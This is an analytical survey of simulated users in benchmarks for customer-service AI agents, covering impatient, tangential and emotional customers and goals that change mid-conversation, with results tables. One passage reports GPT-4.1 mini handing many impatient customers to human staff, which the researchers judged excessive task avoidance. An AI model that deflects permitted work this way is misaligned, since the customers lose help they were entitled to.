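To simulate tangential talk, the program draws a persona from a large collection and has GPT-4o-mini write an unrelated remark, which another call merges into the user's message. If the agent ignores the remark, the user complains. An author could also draw the persona in advance and put all of this into a static prompt, but the program makes sure that the remarks and complaints appear.

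Some incomplete messages are very short, such as "Book train, 2", and are easy to request in a static prompt. The program cuts others off at a random point, as if the user had pressed "send" too early, and the tracker records the missing part as still unsaid. A model working from a prompt alone could imitate the cut, but it would have to keep track of what it had left out.

Impatience is the user behavior that depends most on the program. It requires counting past triggers and making a random draw with a changing probability, and models do both unreliably on their own. It also requires a change of tone that lasts until the end of the conversation.

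### Five agents and four kinds of difficult user

Shim and colleagues tested five agents on 157 of τ-bench's 165 tasks and on 89 booking tasks from MultiWOZ, for which they built a working database and tools. Each agent attempted each task four times with each kind of user. If a user left out any of the facts in its goal, the program discarded the conversation and ran it again, so missing information shouldn't explain the agents' failures. The table shows the percentage of successful runs on τ-bench.

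| Agent | Cooperative | Unavailable services | Tangential | Impatient | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 45.5 | 41.7 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 41.4 | 36.8 | 32.3 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 27.9 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 24.8 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.8 | 18.5 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 12.0 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.0 |

Tangential talk reduced agents' success rates the most, by an average of 29.1 percent across both benchmarks. The average loss was about 18 percent for incomplete messages, 12 percent for unavailable services and 11 percent for impatience. These are relative losses averaged over agents, so small drops by weak agents can have a large influence. For example, GPT-4.1 nano's drop from 12.0 to 6.8 percent on τ-bench is only about five points but counts as a 43 percent loss. Comparing the agents' average success rates instead gives a loss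 of about 24 percent for tangential talk on each benchmark.

Agents omitted required actions more often with tangential users than with cooperative ones. On τ-bench, GPT-4.1 mini made 243 such errors, up from 176. Agents also reached the 30-step limit more often. On MultiWOZ, 44 percent of GPT-4.1 nano's runs failed this way, up from 15 percent.

The simulator directly causes some of the lost steps. In a published retail conversation, the simulated user, James Kovacs, wants to exchange a bookshelf for a camera and mentions how many calories people burn while skiing. The agent doesn't respond to the remark. When it later asks for his order number, he replies only that he is disappointed it said nothing about skiing, so the agent has to apologise and ask again.

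Incomplete user messages did much more harm on MultiWOZ than on τ-bench. The τ-bench agent has the documentation for all its tools in its prompt, while the MultiWOZ agent has to look it up. When messages were incomplete, agents on MultiWOZ more often called tools with invented parameter names, which rarely happened on τ-bench.

### Apologies and the step limit

Impatient users lowered success less than the other kinds of user did, but they made all five agents apologise more on both benchmarks. On τ-bench, the share of messages containing an apology rose from 7 to 24 percent for Qwen3 30B and from 2 to 12 percent for GPT-4.1 mini.

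Shim and colleagues interpret this as a vicious circle in which an apology uses up one of the agent's 30 steps without advancing the task, the delay makes the user angrier, and the agent apologises again until it runs out of steps. The share of runs that failed at the step limit did rise for every agent. On MultiWOZ, for example, it rose from 20 to 31 percent for Qwen3 30B and from 22 to 35 percent for Llama 3.1 70B.

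The loop probably exists, but it doesn't explain the losses very well. Apologies made up 36 percent of GPT-4.1 nano's messages to impatient users on MultiWOZ, the highest share of any agent, yet its success rate rose from 23.6 to 26.7 percent. Qwen3 235B apologised in only 12 percent of its messages and fell from 77.8 to 69.4 percent. An apology also adds no extra step if the agent asks its next question in the same message.

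When the researchers raised the step limit on MultiWOZ from 30 to 50, Qwen3 30B's success with impatient users stayed at 41.0 percent. The extra steps should have helped if apologies had hurt the agent mainly by using up its steps. With tangential users, they raised the agent's success from 27.2 to 34.6 percent, still far below its 47.8 percent with cooperative users.

### The same behaviours from a prompt alone

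Shim and colleagues tested whether the modules were necessary by comparing their simulator with a prompt-only version, which used τ-bench's method with descriptions of the difficult behaviours added to the static prompt. Each user showed two behaviours at once, and the agent was GPT-4.1 mini. The table shows the agent's success rate in percent.

| Simulated user | MultiWOZ, prompt only | MultiWOZ, modules | τ-bench, prompt only | τ-bench, modules |
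|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 93.5 | 92.7 | 38.9 | 45.5 |
| Tangential and incomplete | 87.6 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 34.6 |
| Impatient and tangential | 90.2 | 82.9 | 43.3 | 33.8 |
| Incomplete and impatient | 92.4 | 80.1 | 45.1 | 38.1 |
| Incomplete and unavailable services | 90.4 | 78.1 | 39.3 | 40.0 |
| Impatient and unavailable services | 84.6 | 82.3 | 40.9 | 40.9 |
| Tangential and unavailable services | 84.6 | 86.0 | 39.2 | 36.8 |

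On τ-bench, the agent did slightly better with each of the six prompt-only difficult users than with the prompt-only cooperative user. With the modules, all six difficult users lowered its success rate, by 8 points on average. On MultiWOZ, the difficult users lowered the success rate by an average of 5 points with the prompt alone and 12 with the modules.

The two simulators' success rates differed least when the prompt could fully specify the user's behavior. In five of the six comparisons that involve requests for unavailable services, the rates were within three points. Both simulators have those requests in their instructions before the conversation starts. The gaps were much wider for combinations of impatience, tangents and incomplete messages, which the modules produce during the conversation.

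The agent's τ-bench results also differed between the two cooperative users. It solved 38.9 percent of tasks with the prompt-only user and 45.5 percent with the user that had the tracker and ending verifier. Both figures exclude conversations with missing facts, so the difference may come from the ending verifier, which prevents the user from leaving before the agent has acted. The modules therefore make the user easier to work with in one respect and harder in another, and the raw differences between the columns probably understate the effect of the difficult behaviours.

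*ECom-Bench* (2025), which tests agents on customer support for online shops, suggests that giving the simulated customer a mood in its prompt can lower the agent's score. Qwen-Max played the customer and GPT-4o the agent on 20 tasks. The customer's persona was calm or angry, patient or impatient, and clear or vague.

| Customer | Success in one run (pass^1) | Success in all three runs (pass^3) |
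|---|---|---|
| Calm, patient, clear | 58.3% | 30% |
| Angry, patient, clear | 55.0% | 30% |
| Calm, impatient, clear | 48.1% | 20% |
| Calm, patient, vague | 45.0% | 20% |
| Angry, impatient, vague | 40.0% | 10% |

Anger alone lowered the agent's score by about 3 points, and vagueness lowered it by 13. A vague customer is hard to help because details are missing or unclear, which has little to do with temper. The results are less general than they look because the researchers chose tasks that persona settings strongly affected. There were also only 20 tasks, so a fall in pass^3 from 30 to 10 percent means that the agent reliably solved two tasks instead of six. The two experiments suggest that a static prompt can easily make a simulated user unclear, but can less easily make the user's anger affect the outcome.

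### Harder users and truer users

A lower success rate shows that a simulated user is harder to serve, but not that it behaves like a real customer. So Shim and colleagues asked nine people to compare pairs of conversations, one from each simulator, and choose the one that showed the behaviour more realistically. Three people judged each pair, and the order was random. The version with modules won about 70 percent of the comparisons overall. When simulated users showed only one behaviour, it won 100 percent for incomplete messages, 83 percent for impatience, 70 percent for unavailable services and 67 percent for tangential talk.

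The judges compared two simulated users with each other, so even a clear winner might not resemble a real customer. They were also asked how each behaviour looked, not how often it occurs. A customer who insults the agent may be convincing in a single conversation, but a benchmark where most customers do this would misrepresent a help desk's work.

The researchers consider two of the six combinations less natural. One is impatient with tangential, because people who want fast service rarely chat about other subjects. The other is tangential with incomplete, because tangents are more typical of speech and online posts than of hastily typed messages. These less natural combinations produced the two lowest success rates on τ-bench, and tangential with incomplete was also the hardest combination on MultiWOZ.

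Some reactions are odd even within a single conversation. One MultiWOZ user looking for a hotel also asks about the highest score in golf history. The agent finds the hotel and explains that it has no access to golf records. The user then complains that the question "went completely unanswered", and is still complaining two messages later. The module that checks for ignored remarks seems to have misclassified the agent's reply.

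The test also prevents the agent from transferring users to a human employee. In a preliminary experiment with 240 conversations per condition, GPT-4.1 mini transferred 17 cooperative users and 87 impatient ones. The researchers considered this excessive, so they removed the transfer tool and the eight tasks where a transfer was the correct outcome. This keeps agents from avoiding the task, but it also removes an option many businesses would want them to use, since transferring a furious customer can be good service.

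*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) examines conversations in which the AI's goals partly conflict with the user's, as when an AI hiring manager withholds information. It includes 2,000 simulated conversations across five scenarios, as well as sessions in which real people talked to identically configured AI agents. The simulated users reproduced personality types relatively well, but people appeared to be more sensitive to the AI's observable characteristics. If this also holds for customer service, a simulator could portray an angry customer accurately but misrepresent what makes customers angry.

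However, even an exaggerated user can be useful in training. Shim and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, on 1,308 successful MultiWOZ conversations. When all the conversations involved cooperative users, the agent succeeded with 91.6 percent of cooperative users but only 61.2 percent of users who asked for unavailable services. When 60 percent of the conversations involved difficult users, success with users who asked for unavailable services rose to 85.7 percent, and success with cooperative users didn't fall. This shows that training on a simulated behaviour helps an agent handle the same simulated behaviour, but it doesn't show that the training helps with real people.

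### An emotion in the prompt

Two extensions of τ-bench deal with lasting traits and emotions. *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He et al., 2025) introduced τ-Trait, which gives simulated customers controlled traits such as impatience and confusion. τ-Trait covers four domains, including telecom and telehealth, and has 71 tools. Its tasks need 3.4 tool calls on average and its conversations last 3 to 61 turns, according to a comparison in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi et al., 2026).

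τ-Emotion-Bench, from October 2026, is larger, with 580 tasks in ten domains that range from airlines and banking to schools and basketball. The task instruction describes what the customer wants, and a separate emotion instruction describes how the customer feels. The emotion instruction, e, adds a term to the earlier formula for the user's next message:

P(uₜ | g, e, hₜ)

The emotion e, like the task g, stays the same throughout the conversation, so the prompt is static. The simulated user can still express that emotion differently as the history hₜ grows, for instance when the agent asks an unnecessary question.

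A simulated user's mood combines one of 22 emotions with one of three levels each of politeness, urgency and trust, which makes 22 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 594 combinations. The emotions fall into five families: anger, fear, disgust, sadness and enjoyment. For each task, a model describes how a customer in that situation would probably feel, and a classifier then finds the closest combination. The simulated user receives an ordinary sentence about its mood instead of the labels.

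Singh and colleagues ran the benchmark with two models playing the customer. The choice of customer model had a very large effect on the scores of GLM-5.3, one of the strongest agents.

| GLM-5.3's success | Customer played by Qwen3 235B | Customer played by GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over three runs | 51.9% | 78.6% |
| All three runs, average of the domains | 31.7% | 66.5% |
| All three runs, retail | 45.7% | 94.3% |
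| All three runs, telecom | 2.9% | 40.0% |

The difference of almost 27 points in the average is larger than the 15 points that Jain and Sandhu found between their most and least favourable simulated users. A small agent based on Qwen3 8B also improved, from 38.1 to 54.7 percent, so GLM-5.3 working better with a customer from the same model family doesn't fully explain the difference. GLM-5.3 ranked first when GLM-5.2 played the customer, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked first, at 55.9 percent, when Qwen3 235B did.

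The main scores all come from conversations with emotional customers, so they measure how hard the tasks are but not how much of the difficulty comes from the emotions. A low score could equally be due to the length of the tasks, which need 6.5 tool calls on average, about twice as many as those in τ-bench. Each task also has a version without an emotion instruction, and comparing scores on the two versions can isolate the effect of the emotions.

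The conversations also show a pattern similar to the one for apologies in the earlier experiment. In every group of agents, sympathetic replies were correlated with more follow-up questions. They were also correlated with lower success when the customer's emotion was in the enjoyment family, while some agents did slightly better when they sympathised with sad customers. Sympathy may not cause these differences, since agents may both sympathise and ask more when a task is going badly.

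### Customers who give up

τ-Emotion-Bench keeps τ-bench's stop marker and adds a second one for a user who is too dissatisfied to continue. If the user sends it before the agent completes the task, the reward is −1 instead of 0.

When the customer gives up depends on how the customer model responds to its emotion instruction and the transcript. No program counts the agent's mistakes or sets a limit on the customer's patience. Singh and colleagues generated 7,048 conversations as training data, with Qwen3.8 27B as the agent and Qwen3 235B as the customer. The customer gave up in 526 of them, or 7.5 percent.

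How often customers gave up varied widely between domains. They did so in 29 percent of the school conversations but in less than 1 percent of the telehealth ones, although the agent's success rate was similar in both, at 41 and 44 percent. The agent's failure rate therefore can't be the only reason customers leave. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the conversations may be more annoying in one domain, or the model may apply its own standard of patience inconsistently.

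The emotion instruction had some influence. Frustrated customers made up 13.7 percent of those who gave up, compared with 9.1 percent of those in other failed conversations. For exasperated customers, the figures were 6.8 and 3.2 percent. But the largest group among those who gave up, at 29.3 percent, were customers told to be excited. They were about equally common in the other failed conversations, so excitement apparently did little to keep them talking.

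Singh and colleagues also use the marker to select training data. An agent that keeps asking for things it could look up may eventually solve the task, but if the customer gives up first, the conversation is left out of the training set. Fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on 1,958 of the remaining successful conversations raised its average success rate from 37.6 to 54.7 percent with GLM-5.2 as the customer. The trained models also improved on τ-bench and τ-Trait. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from excluding conversations in which the customer gave up, because training on any set of successful conversations would probably have helped.

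### Does a prompted mood fade?

A simulated customer whose prompt calls for anger could start out furious and say "No problem, thanks!" ten messages later. The experiments on drift found that it levels off, but they measured how well the simulated user matched its whole profile and goal, and an average that broad could easily hide a loss of anger.

The reliability check for τ-Emotion-Bench looks only for invented facts, so it would miss a frustrated customer who becomes friendly for no reason. Singh and colleagues examined 6,961 failed conversations, flagged 449 user messages as possible inventions and had a language model compare them with the task instruction. The model confirmed 124 errors, which affected 1.1 percent of the failed conversations. The rate was no higher than 1.4 percent for any family of emotions, so an emotional prompt doesn't seem to make the simulated user invent many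 facts.

The comparison by Shim and colleagues is compatible with prompted behavior fading over turns. Their prompt-only users hardly affected the agent, while the users with modules did affect it, and their tone stays sarcastic after the first outburst. But the prompt-only users may also have been too mild from the beginning, and success rates don't show which explanation is right. Persistence also isn't the only difference between the two kinds of user, since the modules force outbursts and complaints that a prompt only requests.

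A direct measurement would rate the mood of each user message separately and compare early messages with late ones. The agent's replies would have to be the same in every conversation, because a customer who calms down after an apology and a successful refund isn't drifting from the prompt. In ordinary benchmark runs, it is hard to tell whether the mood fades because the model has lost track of it or because the agent has solved the customer's problem.

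## When the user's goal changes during the conversation

Customers may also change what they want while talking to an agent. Such a goal shift can be small, like a later delivery time, or it can replace the whole request, as when a passenger rebooking a flight decides to cancel the trip. τ-bench avoids the problem because each task has only one correct final database. If the goal changes, checking the final database is no longer enough, because the grader also has to know which goal the customer had when the agent acted.

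Suppose a retail customer asks an agent to cancel an order, then decides to keep it and have it sent to a new address. An agent that cancels at once has done what she wanted at the time, but it has no tool for restoring a cancelled order. If the grader checks only the final database, this agent fails because it can't make the database match her new goal, while a slower agent that is still asking questions when she changes her mind can pass.

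*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that receive new instructions while they work, distinguishes what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world. The agent can always discard knowledge by cutting off the end of the text the model reads, but it can undo changes to the world only if its tools allow it. The paper gives each task a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1, which depends on the available tools. It argues that tasks with a low ratio are harder to adapt to a new goal, whatever method the agent uses.

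One solution is to grade only the end of the conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) take an existing task with a known answer and make it the user's last goal. They then invent earlier goals that lead up to it, so the original grader can score the final answer. This grading is exact for the last turn but doesn't cover what the agent did before it.

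### Three ways to change a goal

The simplest way to create a goal shift is to write it into the static prompt. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, for example, hidden instructions tell the simulated user what to request over a fixed number of rounds. In some tasks the user changes its mind partway through, and in others it deliberately gives wrong information and corrects it later. The change is in the user model's prompt from the start, so the model has to withhold the new goal until the right moment.

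A program can instead inject the change at a set turn. The simulated user can't mention the new goal too early because it doesn't have it yet. Tack and colleagues use this method, as does *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on websites. In the latter, a program interrupts the agent with an addition, a revision or a retraction, and the same task also runs without an interruption. All six models tested had trouble with the interruptions. The agents often kept working from outdated assumptions or failed to reconcile the website's state with the new request.

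The user's goal can also change because of something the agent says. If an agent asks, "Do you still want the blue one?", a customer may realise that she would prefer grey. This is closer to how people make decisions, but two agents given the same task may end up with different user goals, and the grader has to track each goal.

### AgentChangeBench and recovery time

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) contains 315 customer-service tasks: 50 in banking, 100 in airline and 165 in retail. Many are based on τ²-bench. The paper also reports 2,835 task sequences, which equals 315 tasks times three agents times three runs, so this figure apparently counts conversations rather than separate tasks.

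Each task in AgentChangeBench has an ordered list of goals, such as authentication, transactions and dispute. The simulated user moves to the next goal after spending four of its own turns on the current one, after the agent takes a helpful step, or when the agent asks whether there is anything else. The goals are written in advance, but the timing of the shifts depends on the conversation, so a language model reads the transcript afterwards to find where they occurred. This wouldn't be necessary if a program injected the shifts at known turns.

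A published example shows the weakness of this method. The simulated user, Taylor Johnson, is supposed to ask for her bank card to be unlocked and later dispute a $149.99 charge. She makes both requests in her first message, so the planned shift never happens. Near the end she also asks about wire transfer limits, which aren't on her list of goals.

Recovery time consists of three counts, each starting at the turn τ when the user introduces the new goal:

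- acknowledgement = (first turn when the agent addresses the new goal) − τ
- tool = (first turn when it calls a relevant tool) − τ
- outcome = (first turn when it achieves the new goal) − τ

If the user changes goals at turn 10 and the agent responds to the change at turn 12, calls a tool at turn 13 and finishes at turn 15, these steps are counted as 2, 3 and 5 turns after the change. A goal change is "recovered" if the agent acknowledges it and doesn't transfer the user to a human employee, even if the agent doesn't achieve the new goal.

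The agents were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now old models. On the newly written airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2 percent of goal shifts and Claude from 79.2 percent, but Claude had the higher task score, 69.9 percent to GPT-4o's 59.5 percent. Rana and colleagues contrast GPT-4o's recovery rate with 48.6 percent for Gemini, but they state in their appendix that they lacked the credits to measure Gemini on these tasks.

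In most of the published results, the recovery rate and the rate of transfers to a human add up to almost 100 percent. On the older airline tasks, for example, Gemini recovered from 32.1 percent of goal shifts and transferred the user in 67.9 percent. So a low recovery rate mainly shows that an agent transfers users, and is weak evidence of whether it noticed the new goal.

The number of detected shifts also differed between agents. On the new retail tasks, the model that read the transcripts detected 50 shifts with GPT-4o, 71 with Gemini and 134 with Claude. Either the simulated users often failed to reach their second goal, or the model missed the shift when they did.

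AgentChangeBench can't show how much goal shifts lower success, because Rana and colleagues report no matching results without shifts. They describe agents that detect the new goal late, repeat tool calls and ask for confirmation too often. Repetition was the most widespread of these failures, and 89.1 percent of GPT-4o's calls on the new retail tasks counted as redundant. Without a comparison, it is unclear whether GPT-4o would have repeated fewer calls if the goal had stayed the same.

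### IntentFlux: adding, deleting and replacing goals

Yanjie Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, give a more exact account of what a changing goal is. Their benchmark, IntentFlux, represents the user's wishes as a set of small goals, G = {g₁, …, gₙ}, and allows three kinds of edit:

- Add(g): G becomes G ∪ {g}
- Delete(g): G becomes G \ {g}
- Replace(g, g′): G becomes (G \ {g}) ∪ {g′}

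Suppose a customer ordering food starts with two goals, a large margherita and delivery at 6 pm. The set of goals then changes four times.

| Edit | Goals in force afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | margherita, 6 pm |
| Add(deliver to my flat) | margherita, 6 pm, flat |
| Add(a bottle of cola) | margherita, 6 pm, flat, cola |
| Replace(6 pm, 7 pm) | margherita, 7 pm, flat, cola |
| Delete(a bottle of cola) | margherita, 7 pm, flat |

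The last row is the final goal set, G*, and the grader scores the agent's answer against it. An order for 6 pm or one that includes cola is wrong, even though the customer wanted each at some point.

In IntentFlux's terms, 6 pm is a variant, a plausible value that the user later replaces. The cola is a decoy, a plausible wish that the user later withdraws. IntentFlux keeps a decoy only if obeying it would change the grade. For example, a withdrawn request for the courier to ring twice would be useless as a decoy if the grader checked only the food, time and address, because an agent that followed it would still pass.

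As in the work by Tack and colleagues, the final goal set comes from an existing task with its own grader, and the variants and decoys appear earlier in the conversation. A program keeps the edits in queues and selects one for each turn. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then puts it into words. After the last edit, the user asks for the final answer without repeating what it should contain. In a sample of 100 messages, 96 expressed the intended edit correctly.

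The main test has 125 tasks, including programming, school maths, database queries, function calls and summaries. The table shows the percentage of tasks that earned full marks when the agent received the final goals in one message and when it had to work them out from a conversation. The "easy" level allows up to one variant per goal and one decoy, the "medium" level up to three of each, and the "hard" level up to five of each.

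| Agent | One message | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0 | 44.8 | 31.2 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2 | 38.4 | 32.0 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 22.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 | 34.4 | 24.0 | 18.4 |
| HY3 | 59.2 | 32.8 | 30.4 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 59.2 | 28.8 | 24.0 | 23.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.4 | 36.8 | 37.6 | 20.0 |
| GLM 5.2 | 57.6 | 36.8 | 30.4 | 23.2 |

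The average score of the eight agents falls from 60.2 percent with a single message to 21.6 percent at the hard level. The first figure looks low because 42 of the tasks ask for summaries or descriptions of tables, where full marks are almost impossible. Gemini 3.5 Flash got full marks on none of those tasks in either condition. It solved 79 of the other 83 from a single message and 33 at the hard level.

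When Yanjie Zhang and colleagues read the conversations, they found that agents often correctly left a deleted goal out of the answer. A common failure in function calling was to notice that a goal had been replaced but put the new value in the wrong place. In the food order, this would be like entering "7" as the number of pizzas.

The tasks in the table require only a final answer, so nothing the agent does along the way is irreversible. In a separate test, Qwen3.5 122B attempted 100 VitaBench tasks using tools. Its average score, which gives partial credit, fell from 69.7 percent with unchanged goals to 59.4 percent with revised goals, but the model fully solved 19 percent of the tasks in both conditions. The loss in average score disappeared when the simulated user repeated the complete final goal at the end, so restating the goal can hide the problem.

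### Length, disclosure and revision

A conversation with revisions is longer than a single message. It also reveals the task piece by piece, which lowers scores even when the goal never changes. To test the effect of length, Yanjie Zhang and colleagues built a control with equally many turns, in which the user states the final requirements in the first message and afterwards only confirms that nothing has changed. Qwen3.5 122B averaged 77.8 percent with one message, 73.4 percent in the control and 46.9 percent with revisions. In other runs, the same model scored as low as 23 percent with revisions, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but length alone clearly explains little of it.

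The control removes both gradual disclosure and revisions, so it can't show which of the two caused the rest of the loss. The exception was school maths, where the model's score fell from 95.2 to 66.7 percent in the control and was also 66.7 percent with revisions. The extra turns were enough to cause the whole loss there, apparently because the model committed to an answer too early.

Tack and colleagues provide some evidence on the effect of revisions alone. In their main experiment, the user twice reveals a detail, twice revises one and twice switches to a related task. Average accuracy across nine models fell from 97.4 to 79.3 percent on school maths, and GPT-5.5's fell from 99.0 to 80.5. They then varied one type of change at a time with four of the models. Accuracy dropped as they added revisions, and also as they added disclosures of an unchanged goal. Revisions therefore lower accuracy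 on their own, but some of the loss in the mixed conversations would have occurred without them.

The software tasks show how a limit on tool calls can distort the result. Three of the nine agents fell to 0 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 86 to 84 percent and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 76. GPT-5.1, one of the three, used up its 100 tool calls per turn, mostly searching the code, so its score of zero doesn't mean that it misunderstood every revised request.

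Telling the agent the current goal recovers only part of the lost performance. When Yanjie Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 122B the exact final set of goals before its last answer, its average score rose from 36.7 to 54.9 percent, still far below the 77.8 percent it reached with one message. Its history still contained the earlier conversation, including any conclusions it had drawn from outdated goals. GPT-4o showed a similar gap when Laban and colleagues restated an unchanged task at the end, so the difficulty also occurs when goals stay the same.

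### Silent changes in retail and airline tasks

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zheyuan Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects more cleanly on τ²-bench's own tasks. Its benchmark, Drift-Bench++, adds goal shifts to the retail and airline domains and to WebShop, a simulated online shop. The user's first request is already faulty, for example because it omits a detail. The researchers can turn the goal shifts off while keeping the requests, tools and rules the same.

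Before the conversation, a program breaks each task into its requirements. In retail, these are the arguments of every tool call that must change the database, such as the item number of a replacement keyboard. The program then collects alternative goals that add a requirement, remove one, replace a value or switch to another task, and executes each to check that it is possible and has a known correct result.

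The simulated user normally starts with 10 points of patience. Each question from the agent reduces this by 2 points and each rejected proposal by 4, while using tools doesn't reduce it. Once patience falls to a set threshold, a scheduled shift can occur, with a probability of 0.6. The shift doesn't depend on the content of the agent's messages, but an agent that asks more questions reaches later thresholds sooner.

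The agent can also trigger a shift by asking about something the customer might reconsider. Suppose a customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and the agent asks which switches she prefers. She answers "clicky", but may then decide she prefers quiet ones. The default user reconsiders after 20 percent of such questions. Each shift the agent triggers uses up one of the scheduled opportunities, so asking more questions can't increase the maximum number of shifts.

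The customer doesn't announce any of these changes, such as her new preference for quiet switches, but her later answers reflect them. A program tracks the current goal and decides what the user may reveal, while the language model only interprets questions and writes the replies.

In retail and airline, Zheyuan Zhang and colleagues check whether the agent has completed the actions that the current goal requires, rather than whether the final database matches exactly. The agent may already have ordered the clicky keyboard when the goal changes, and that leftover order doesn't automatically make the run a failure. This check doesn't fully solve the problem in retail, because the store allows only one exchange per order. If the agent has already used it, the new exchange may be impossible. In WebShop, they rule out goal shifts after a purchase.

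The comparison with and without goal shifts used DeepSeek V4 Pro in three setups. One couldn't ask the user questions, and one could ask freely. The third kept a record of the user's current requirements, checked its result against them and reused questioning strategies from earlier conversations. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Domain | Agent | No shifts | With shifts | Difference |
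|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | No questions | 73.4 | 49.9 | −23.5 |
| Retail | Free questions | 86.9 | 67.6 | −19.3 |
| Retail | Record and checks | 86.4 | 71.4 | −15.0 |
| Airline | No questions | 56.9 | 46.6 | −10.3 |
| Airline | Free questions | 62.5 | 55.3 | −7.2 |
| Airline | Record and checks | 63.1 | 59.5 | −3.7 |

The retail losses are far larger than the variation between runs, but the smallest airline loss is not. The averages also include conversations without a shift. In retail conversations where a shift changed the correct result, the three agents succeeded only 33.3, 56.1 and 60.5 percent of the time. Without shifts, the agent that kept a record did no better than the one that simply asked, so its advantage in retail appeared only when goals changed.

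Zheyuan Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, Qwen3.7 Max, Doubao 2.0 Pro and GLM-4.7, but only in conversations where the user's goal shifted. GPT-5.5 had the highest success rate in both domains, at 79.6 percent in retail and 70.0 percent in airline when it kept a record and checked its results.

To find out why agents failed, the program took failed conversations in which a goal shift had changed the correct result and regraded the final submissions against the old goal. Between 66 and 74 percent of these submissions were correct for the old goal in retail, compared with 35 to 42 percent in airline and 8 to 10 percent in WebShop. Solving an outdated request was therefore the most common failure in retail, and a benchmark with unchanged goals would have counted those submissions as successes. The retail figure may be somewhat too high, because an agent that completed the old request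 and then tried but failed to complete the new one could also pass the second check.

Not all of these failures are the agent's fault. With the default user, a shift can become due before the agent has done anything. If the agent makes a proposal straight away, the program applies the shift first and judges the proposal against the new goal. An agent can therefore deliver exactly what the customer asked for and be rejected, and only 30 percent of rejections include a hint about what is wrong. The agent can still ask, but the rejection uses up 4 of the customer's 10 points of patience, leaving enough for at most three questions. Real customers often say when they change their minds. The users in IntentFlux do too, and agents' performance still fell a great deal there, even though they were told of every revision.

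This matters more to a business whose customers often change their minds. Zheyuan Zhang and colleagues looked for goal changes in 16,596 conversations from a commercial agent platform and found all four types. They also report that, among the conversations on which two model judges agreed, 23.7 percent contained some mismatch between the request and what the user wanted. That figure includes omitted details and mistakes, so it doesn't measure how many users changed their goals.

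## Rewriting the user's prompt at every turn

*COMPASS*, by researchers at Apple and several US universities, splits the work between a program and a language model much as Drift-Bench++ does, but uses the split to control how requirements are gradually revealed.

ToolTurns and TEA-Bench switch between a few prepared prompts, and the modules in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* mostly edit a message after the model has written it. The program in *COMPASS* instead fills in several fields of the prompt before each reply.

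The benchmark has 281 tasks in which an agent plans a trip to a US national park. Of these, 142 need only a hotel, 69 also need flights, and 70 need a hotel, flights and a park permit. Every user has hard constraints, such as a budget, and a goal, such as the lowest price, that ranks the plans meeting those constraints. A program finds all valid plans in advance by exhaustive search. A plan is feasible if it meets every constraint, and under the main score it is optimal if it ranks in the top 5 percent of feasible plans.

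### One turn of a hotel search

In one published task, a solo hiker wants the cheapest six-night stay at Death Valley in August 2025, for at most $1,400. He doesn't mention at first that the hotel must be within 40 km of the park and have air conditioning. Suppose the agent recommends a $900 motel 60 km away.

The agent has to attach the ID of the exact booking offer so a program can look up the motel in the database. The program compares the offer with the constraints the hiker has disclosed so far. The motel passes because he hasn't mentioned the distance yet. The program then decides at random whether he discloses another constraint. If so, it adds an instruction to mention the 40 km limit. It also fills in the result of the check, the constraints already disclosed and whether the hiker should question the recommendation.

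GPT-5 plays the user. Before writing each reply, it works through five points in writing, such as whether the agent asked a question. The hiker might say, "The price is great, but I can't stay more than 40 km from the park." The prompt forbids the model to look for violations itself, so it reports only those in the check result. The model can't mention air conditioning too early because the prompt doesn't include it yet. By contrast, the model playing John Smith had his phone number from the start.

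If the agent asks about a hidden constraint, such as "Do you need air conditioning?", the prompt contains no answer, and its rules require the model to ignore the question. The hiker may then insist on air conditioning two turns later. An agent therefore gains little by asking, although asking was a large part of the difficulty in AppWorld-UL. The benchmark mainly tests whether an agent can revise its plan as requirements arrive and find the best remaining option.

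### How long the user takes

At the start of each conversation, the program chooses a disclosure speed. A slow user discloses a constraint with a probability of 0.4 to 0.6 per turn, a medium user with 0.6 to 0.8, and a fast user with 0.8 to 1.0. If the probability is p, each constraint takes 1/p turns on average, so the expected time for m hidden constraints is

E[T] = m / p

With three hidden constraints, a user with p = 0.5 needs 3/0.5 = 6 turns on average, and a user with p = 0.9 needs 3/0.9 ≈ 3.3. The number of turns varies much more for the user with p = 0.5.

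| Probability per turn | Average turns for three constraints | Finished after three turns | Still hiding something after six turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 13% | 34% |
| 0.7 | 4.3 | 34% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 73% | 0.1% |

As with the voucher example, a program could make these draws beforehand and write them into a static prompt, as in "mention the distance in your second reply". But the model would then have to count its replies and hold back constraints already in its prompt, neither of which the dynamic prompt requires.

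### 108 types of user

Disclosure speed is one of four behavioural axes. The program chooses a setting on each axis at random before the conversation begins.

| Axis | Settings | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Slow, medium or fast (a third each) | How soon the user states new constraints |
| Trust | Trusting (80%) or questioning (20%) | Whether the user asks the agent to verify its plan once all constraints are known |
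| Checking | Reliable (50%) or unreliable (50%) | Whether the user notices violations |
| Conversation style | Nine styles | Tone only |

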